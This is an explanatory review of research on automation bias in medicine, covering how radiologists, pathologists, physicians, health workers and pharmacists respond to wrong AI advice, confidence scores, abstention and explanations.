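In one illustration, 90% of cancers are easy to detect. Readers miss 14% of these with a correct prompt and 18% without one, so the prompt makes little difference. They miss 40% of hard cancers with a prompt and 90% without. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of hard ones, and readers using it miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would lower that figure only to 18.7%. The same improvement on hard cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth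 of cancers are hard. With perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they would still dismiss some cancers it had marked.

A developer who wants to help readers should therefore focus on detecting the cancers that readers miss but would recall if prompted. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues argue that this could do more good than raising the software's average accuracy. It may also be difficult, because a learned model has little to detect when a cancer leaves little trace on an image.

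### Planted errors and newer software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software of the 1990s marked so many harmless spots that radiologists learned to discount its prompts. Newer systems are more accurate, and some suggest an assessment as well as a location. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when such an assessment is wrong. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images and helping doctors decide what to do next, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

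| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is compatible with the finding that prompts hurt the most able British readers most. Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by years of experience and measured how often they chose the right category, while Povyakalo and colleagues grouped readers by ability and measured how many cancers they missed because of the prompts. Weak readers would miss many hard cancers even without prompts, so prompts cannot make them miss many more.

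The gap between the columns may overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. A fairer baseline would be the same radiologists' ratings of the same 12 mammograms with no suggestion. Some errors, such as confusing BI-RADS 1 with BI-RADS 2, would also not change the patient's care, since both categories normally lead back to routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the tool was simulated.

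An experiment at the University of Nottingham answers some of these objections by using a real commercial AI system and comparing readers with themselves. The participants, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, were ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. In July 2026, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers always saw the cases without AI first, so any memory of them should have helped in the second round.

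Eye tracking showed that with the AI on, the readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 before, a decline of about 6%. They also spent about 4% less time on each point. These changes were small, whereas sensitivity fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers they missed and decided that they were harmless, as the British analysis of individual spots also suggested. But the eye-tracking figures are averages over a whole case, so they could hide a failure to look at the cancer itself.

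False prompts did less damage. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The Nottingham researchers advise developers to give priority to reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more and 25 seconds over cases with none. Those two aims conflict unless the software improves, because lowering the threshold for a prompt would catch more cancers but also mark more healthy tissue. The images that remained unmarked would also look even safer to readers.

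### Correct first judgments that changed

The 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts depends on what counts as a correct judgment. They counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25%. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above 25% when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

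The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of them, they crossed the 25% line, the one point on the scale that affects treatment, to agree with the AI. They corrected an earlier mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgment 38 times. Although more of these changes were wrong than right, the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time.

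Small shifts are enough to cause this. In the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number that someone has seen. An expert who thought that a sample had 20% tumour cells, and then saw the AI's estimate of 40%, would tend to settle near 30%. That estimate would be on the wrong side of the threshold even though the expert had rejected half of the AI's correction.

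A ten-second countdown, applied to half of the cases, raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The average error in reversals was also larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, but there were only 19 reversals in each condition and the errors varied widely, so this difference could be due to chance.

The 7% figure is also hard to interpret as a risk. Its denominator is all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice must be higher. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI, because people are inconsistent. In the British mammography trial, the same reader reached a different decision about the same case roughly 28% of the time. Only a group that repeated the task unaided could show how many reversals would have happened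 anyway.

### Why screening trials find a benefit

The best evidence on current software from outside the laboratory is favourable. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, which led the trial, the AI used a risk score to send each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious findings for them.

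*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers. These results show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than in standard screening, where it was 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in reading work, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. PRAIM, a large study in Germany's screening programme, also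 found a higher detection rate with AI, but radiologists there chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The same readers can do better with AI in a screening programme and worse in an experiment, because the experiments include a higher proportion of cancers that the software misses. Suppose that prompts raise sensitivity by 8 percentage points (an invented figure) for cancers that the software marks, and lower it by 32 points, as in Nottingham, for cancers that it misses. If the software misses 10% of cancers, overall sensitivity rises by 4 points. If it misses 35%, as it did in the Nottingham test set, overall sensitivity falls by 6 points. At a miss rate of 20%, overall sensitivity does not change.

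In addition to prompts, MASAI used the AI's scores to decide which mammograms got a second reader, so radiologists' time went to the women at highest risk. Part of the benefit may have come from that, so the trial can't show how the marks alone affected a reader's judgment. A woman whose cancer got a low score would have had one reader instead of two, and that reader would probably have seen no mark.

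A benefit in one programme does not guarantee a benefit in others. Regulators approved the older CAD software based partly on studies that counted how many overlooked cancers it would have marked. That method accounts for cancers that both the reader and the software miss, but not for how the prompts influence the reader. Alberdi and colleagues describe a later study of more than 200,000 patients at 43 American screening centres, which found that CAD barely improved cancer detection and that readers who used it recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies.

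MASAI's interval cancers are the best place to look for harm from false reassurance, since they could include cancers that both the AI and the reader missed. Their rate did not rise, which is good evidence that such harm did not outweigh the benefits, but false reassurance could still account for some of the roughly 82 cases in the AI group. To find out, researchers could show new readers the original mammograms for the interval cancers that the AI had left unmarked, giving only half of the readers the AI's output.

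## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice by a language model

A physician who asks ChatGPT about a patient gets several paragraphs listing possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and tests to order next. This is more to check than a mark on a mammogram, which a radiologist can check by looking at one spot. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. Doctors can ask it about any case, including those outside their own experience, where they are least likely to spot a mistake.

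*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to wrong diagnostic advice from a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

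*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis on the list earned one point. The other items earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for the best one. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

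| Average per case | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for the reasoning score (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the final diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because three of the six cases in the second column contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 23 points, and the share of correct final diagnoses fell from 90.5% to about 62%. A wrong final diagnosis loses only two points, a small part of the total, so the physicians must also have done worse on the evidence, the alternatives or the next steps. That matters in practice because a well-chosen next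 test can expose a wrong diagnosis before it does harm.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop was due to automation bias. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the flawed advice, while others may have been unable to solve the case alone and missed out on the help that the other group received. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much, if at all, the 20 hours of training helped.

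### Why errors in free text are hard to notice

NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap". A colleague who is unsure of a diagnosis will often hesitate or say so, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

The reasons a model gives for a wrong diagnosis can mislead the physician further. Suppose a man has chest pain, and the model suggests acid reflux because the pain burns and comes on after meals. The physician checks the notes and finds both details there. But the model has left out that the pain also comes on when the man climbs stairs, which points to his heart. Checking the stated reasons does not reveal this omission, so the physician has to reread the whole case, which is the work the advice was supposed to save.

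An error may also appear in text that is otherwise correct. If one of 20 statements in a recommendation is wrong, a physician who checks five at random has a one-in-four chance of checking that one. More often, all five will be correct, and the physician will have more reason to trust the rest. In practice, physicians check what surprises them, so a plausible error is even more likely to go unnoticed.

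People may not be able to tell from experience whether advice has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Students in both groups rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their diagnoses had improved.

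### Patient outcomes that contradicted the AI

Doctors might stop trusting an AI that keeps recommending an ineffective treatment, because they would see their patients fail to recover. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

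The participants then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct answer as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Working drug, "high" sensitivity | Working drug, "low" sensitivity | Useless drug, "high" sensitivity | Useless drug, "low" sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
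| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, acting on the labels made them look true. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and 48% of the "low" ones, simply because more of the "high" patients got the drug. This is another self-fulfilling prophecy, like the radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues imagined. To discover that the labels were wrong, a participant had to compare recovery among the treated patients alone.

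That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The average participant left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, yet rated the drug as at least moderately effective. In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many participants reported that percentage and forgot to subtract the recoveries that would have happened without the drug.

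The participants knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have validated. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The team had already found the same pattern among members of the public in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, without attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with doctors, the participants' opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on whom they treated.

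Still, the experiments weaken any safety argument that relies on users learning from feedback. To learn this way, doctors must find out what happened to their patients, do so soon enough, and work out what would have happened under a different decision. The experiments made the first two as easy as possible, but participants failed at the third. In a real clinic, doctors may not even learn the outcome, because a patient who never comes back may have recovered or gone to another doctor.

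A hospital can do this better than any one doctor. In the first experiment, the average participant treated only about 17 "low" patients, too few to estimate the recovery rate reliably. A hospital could pool thousands of cases, and could hide the AI's label for a random sample of patients to see whether the label made any difference.

### Do written cases exaggerate the problem?

Neither study involved sick patients, so participants' mistakes harmed no one. The Pakistani physicians also received advice containing errors in half of their cases, and they couldn't ask patients further questions. Doctors might therefore do much better at their real jobs.

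Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers, who want to finish quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that were not part of their work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants who had no incentive to check the AI properly.

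That explanation is plausible, but it rests on about a dozen studies that differed in many other ways. Expertise alone does not always protect people from wrong advice, which misled the pathologists and the Nottingham mammogram readers even though they were experts doing familiar tasks. Neither experiment put a patient at risk, so neither shows how much the stakes matter.

The large number of planted errors exaggerates the total damage, but it doesn't obviously make a physician more likely to accept any particular error. It may make this less likely, because people watch a system more closely after seeing it fail. On the estimates above, physicians reached the correct final diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with good advice and about 62% with bad advice. If the advice were wrong in 4% of cases instead of half, they would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 76% in the trial. The trial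 had no control group of physicians working without the model, so we don't know whether 89% is better than they would manage alone.

### Language models in working clinics

The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o reads the officer's notes during the visit. If it finds no problem, it shows a green tick. For a moderate concern it shows a yellow bell, and for a serious one, a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose heart condition a specialist later confirmed.

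*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool. An earlier version gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The developers also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this would have been too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They chose instead to run it each time the clinician finishes a part of the notes.

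Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. A more serious concern is that independent physicians judged the errors from the written notes, so clinicians who only wrote better notes could appear to have given better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

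Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little, and a large effect is unlikely. Again, the officers who used it wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

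A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and disregarded the rest. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. It had rated all but 82 of the alerts as safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice. In these clinics, under-reliance seems to have been a much bigger problem than automation bias, although some officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

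However, the panel looked only at red alerts. A green tick, like an unmarked mammogram, could reassure an officer who had just made a mistake. Finding out how often this happened would require reviewing visits in which the tool raised no concern.

Working conditions also affect how well results from written cases apply to real consultations. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The median visit in the Kenyan trial took 11 minutes, including talking to and examining the patient. Clinicians seeing real patients often have less time to check the AI's advice, even though they have more reason to.

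GPT-4o's successors make fewer mistakes, so wrong advice should be rarer now than it was in these studies, but the remaining mistakes may be just as hard to notice.

### Which bad advice health workers followed

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether people can filter out a language model's bad advice in a real clinic. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each one, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care.

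The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to compare these recommendations with the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The share of each kind that health workers adopted shows how well they told the two apart.

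| Recommended change | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All changes, including to the history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Physicians can be wrong too, so some of the changes in the right-hand column may have been improvements. But the health workers seem to have filtered out very little of the LLM's advice. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because each report required a written explanation, and said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95%.

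The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, but academic physicians who reviewed the records of 59 selected patients rated the revised plans clearly higher. The academic physicians may have been better judges because they had more training. Alternatively, the plans may have improved mainly on paper, which is a reason for caution about the Kenyan results based on written notes.

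An LLM correctly advised one health worker to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. This was a mistake, even though the patient turned out to have malaria and the drug would have been right by luck.

The health workers were best at rejecting bad advice meant for the patient and worst at rejecting unnecessary tests. General medical knowledge is often enough to recognise poor advice about diet or rest, for example. To reject a test, a health worker has to estimate how likely the patient is to have the disease, and ordering the test looks like the careful choice. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia, one of which came back positive.

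An unnecessary blood test does little damage, but the same kind of error is far more dangerous when the LLM recommends the wrong drug, or a diagnosis that stops the doctor from looking for the right one. The Pakistani physicians had other references and time to consult them, but they would probably have had to work through the case again themselves to refute a plausible diagnosis that came with reasons.

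## Pharmacists and doctors shown confidence scores or no answer at all

The health workers in Kano adopted the language model's good and bad recommendations at almost the same rate. Nothing on the screen showed them which recommendations were doubtful. Many machine-learning systems could show this, because they compute a probability for each possible answer. Developers can display the probability as a confidence score, or use it to decide when the system should abstain, meaning that it withholds its answer and leaves the case to the operator.

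A score is useful only if it is well calibrated. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) defines perfect calibration as the condition that, for every score s, the share of cases with that score that turn out positive equals s. To measure calibration, developers sort outputs into bins, such as scores between 80% and 90%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that proved correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

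Neural networks tend to give confidence scores that are too high. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days when it rains on only 70% of them. Developers can correct such scores after training by using new cases to measure how often predictions with each raw score are right.

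### The same wrong answer with different scores

Suppose a system wrongly attributes a patient's breathlessness to pneumonia. The doctor will probably recheck the case if the screen shows 55% confidence, but may not if it shows 95%. With no score, the doctor has only a general opinion of the system to guide that decision. The table gives invented figures for how doctors might respond to this wrong answer and to a right one.

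| Score shown with the answer | Doctors who follow it if it is wrong | Doctors who reject it if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% |
| None | 50% | 20% |

Now suppose the system is perfectly calibrated and gives 1,000 answers, 900 at 95% confidence and 100 at 55%. It is then wrong 45 times at each score. Doctors respond as in the first table.

| Display | Wrong answers followed, of 90 | Right answers rejected, of 910 |
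|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45 | 182 |
| Calibrated scores | 45 | 70 |
| 95% on every answer | 72 | 46 |

In this example, calibrated scores make doctors reject far fewer right answers, but doctors follow just as many wrong ones as before. They are less likely to follow the 45 wrong answers with low scores and more likely to follow the 45 with high scores. The overconfident system in the last row has an expected calibration error of only four percentage points, since it reports 95% confidence and is right 91% of the time, yet doctors follow 60% more wrong answers than they do with calibrated scores. A small average error in the scores can therefore cause many more mistakes if it hides the cases that doctors should have checked.

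*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, provides experimental evidence of both effects. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice given with high, medium or low confidence. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time. They then calculated the ratio of mistakes people made in response to the advice to good responses, so a value above 1 means that mistakes were more common.

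| Mistake | Advice with high confidence | Advice with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.53 | 5.96 |

High confidence made wrong advice more damaging, but most people who started with a right answer kept it. Low confidence on right advice did more harm in this experiment, because most people who started with a wrong answer ignored the advice. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice came with low confidence, and by only two points on the others.

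The 20-point gain overstates what calibration can achieve. Fregosi and colleagues counted an answer as well calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated real system would be wrong on one in 20 of the answers it gave with 95% confidence. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each combination of advice and confidence had only a few puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the results.

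### Pharmacists checking pills

Before a patient receives a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the vial contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues studied this check in a randomised trial. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled vials with reference images and accepted or rejected each vial. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials without AI and 100 with it.

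Half the pharmacists used a "black-box" display, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The others used an "uncertainty-aware" display, which also showed a histogram of the model's probabilities for different drugs. The model normally identifies over 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it would fail more often. It gave wrong advice on 18 of the 100 vials.

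| AI's advice | Vials | Correct decisions, no AI | Correct decisions, black box | Correct decisions, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject a misfilled vial | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accept a misfilled vial | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rightly accept a correct vial | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly reject a correct vial | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All vials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

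The column without AI repeats its figures because those vials came with no advice and were either misfilled or correct. They were also different vials from the ones checked with AI, so comparisons with that column are less reliable.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug. The evidence for this is thin because only two vials came with such advice, so each group of 15 pharmacists made just 30 of these decisions. The scores of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions.

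The histogram's effect on the other misfilled vials is better supported. Across all misfilled vials, pharmacists missed about 18 of 360 with the histogram and 34 with the black box. They also rejected about 86 correct vials with the histogram and 52 with the black box, which is why overall accuracy was higher with the black box. The histogram therefore led to about two more unnecessary double-checks for each extra misfill caught. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, since a double-check takes little time and the wrong drug can kill a patient.

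The trade-off would be much worse in a pharmacy where misfilled vials are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 vials are misfilled, that the AI's advice is always right, and that pharmacists behave as they did in the trial. With the histogram, they would catch about four more misfilled vials and make roughly 500 more unnecessary double-checks. That might still be worthwhile, but busy pharmacists might start to skip the checks.

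Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubt the AI and reject more vials of every kind. This fits three of the four situations, but when the AI wrongly rejected a correct vial, pharmacists with the histogram were less likely to reject the vial than those with the black box. The histogram seems to have made pharmacists better at judging the AI's rejections but somewhat less confident in its acceptances.

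Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster, even though they had more to look at. They averaged 4.8 to 7.6 seconds across the four situations, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for those with the black box. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected a correct vial, which suggests that they noticed the conflict. In the other three situations, pharmacists with the histogram were faster than without AI, but the black box saved no time in any situation. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average, which may account for some of its speed.

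### Clinicians told that the model defers to them

A system could also hide its doubtful answers so that they cannot mislead anyone. Researchers often estimate the benefit of such a system by assuming that, when an answer is hidden, people decide as they would have with no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, mostly doctors who treat hospital patients.

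Each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have any combination of them or none. Clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. They did three cases without AI and six with a model that scored each disease from 0 to 100. The researchers picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. One group saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the model's remaining predictions.

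The table covers only the 28 unreliable predictions.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent diseases diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy by preventing false diagnoses. But clinicians who saw the deferral message missed at least as many diseases as those who saw the bad predictions. Compared with having no AI, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments in relative terms. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

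Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, or may have concentrated on the diseases for which they could see a score. They also suggest that clinicians may have overthought the cases, because the message made them seem slightly harder. But overthinking should produce more false diagnoses as well as more missed ones, and these clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI, which fits the other two explanations better.

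Misunderstanding the instructions is a less likely cause, because before starting, clinicians had to correctly answer a question confirming that a deferral didn't indicate whether the disease was present. They may have known this and still given the missing score some weight, as the pilots in Mosier's experiment knew the rule about engine fires and didn't apply it. Treating a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent was particularly unwise here, because the disease was present in roughly half of the cases with withheld predictions and apparently in only about a third of all cases.

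Clinicians were still most accurate overall when the system withheld its unreliable predictions. In cases where the AI's predictions were reliable, clinicians were right 80% of the time without AI and about 85% with it. Weighting the reliable and unreliable sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the unreliable ones hidden. These estimates assume that the system can identify its unreliable predictions, but Jabbour and colleagues selected them by hand, using the true diagnoses.

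Abstention can be a hazard contribution mode, but it is hard to place in Smith and colleagues' scheme because it gives no diagnosis to compare with the true one. An analyst can instead ask whether the system was right to withhold its prediction. If it was, and the developers had planned for this, the abstention is "expected and accurate". A clinician who then leaves pneumonia untreated endangers the patient even though the output was correct, much as the lane-keeping car drifted out of its lane after measuring its distance correctly. If the system withholds a good prediction, the abstention is "expected with error". The guideword "no" should lead an analyst to consider both cases, but only if the analyst treats abstention as an output and not just as a safeguard.

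### Percentages, frequencies and highlighted words

If people misread scores, a clearer display might help. Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin images showed cancer, before and after seeing a model's answer. The model was right on 12 of the images. One group saw no score, one saw the raw percentage and one saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency: of 100 similar samples, the model would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

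Only the frequency group switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was higher. But the sentence they read was also longer than the percentage version and contained an extra, smaller number, and either difference could have made people think harder. The review *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the evidence for using frequencies over percentages as inconclusive.

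The frequency display also did not protect people from wrong advice. Participants who initially disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it in 12 of 21 cases with the display and in 8 of 18 with no score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's confidence was sometimes misleading. It classified one cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer.

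This error also shows why abstention is harder in practice than in Jabbour's experiment. The model's three wrong answers had raw confidences of 94%, 82% and 64%. Withholding every answer below 80% would have hidden only one of them, along with at least two correct answers. The answer that missed the cancer would still have been shown, and users who knew that the system hid its doubtful answers might have trusted it more.

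Nizri and colleagues adjusted the scores to fit how people perceive probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so if they read "90%" as 80%, the system would display 90% when the model's estimate was 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, this brought people's decisions closer to the model's predictions, while calibration alone did not. But following a model more closely is safer only when the model is right. The displayed number is also deliberately false and would mislead anyone who took it literally.

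Showing people confidence scores from a poor model can be worse than showing them none. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify noisy photographs with the help of one of three models. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate model and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. The least accurate model also had the worst calibration, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of accuracy and calibration.

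A language model's answer can contain many claims, so one confidence score may be too coarse. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions using a language model that was wrong half the time. Each group saw either no uncertainty or the uncertainty of the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

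The drop in outside checking is worrying because the model's own score is not independent evidence. A further problem is that word-level scores measure how predictable a word was. A true statement may get a low score because the model was choosing between two synonyms, and a familiar falsehood may get a high one.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge an answer by its reasons. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 multiple-choice questions about which drug to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 points among five options to show how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right on about 73% of questions, and could revise their points. Some students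 received only a recommendation, while others also received the model's reasons.

Explanations raised the average points students gave the correct drug from 87.4 to 93.7 when the advice was right, but lowered them from 14.3 to 9.4 when it was wrong. The drop was largest among students who had chosen the correct drug before seeing wrong advice, from 35.7 points without explanations to 21.3 with them.

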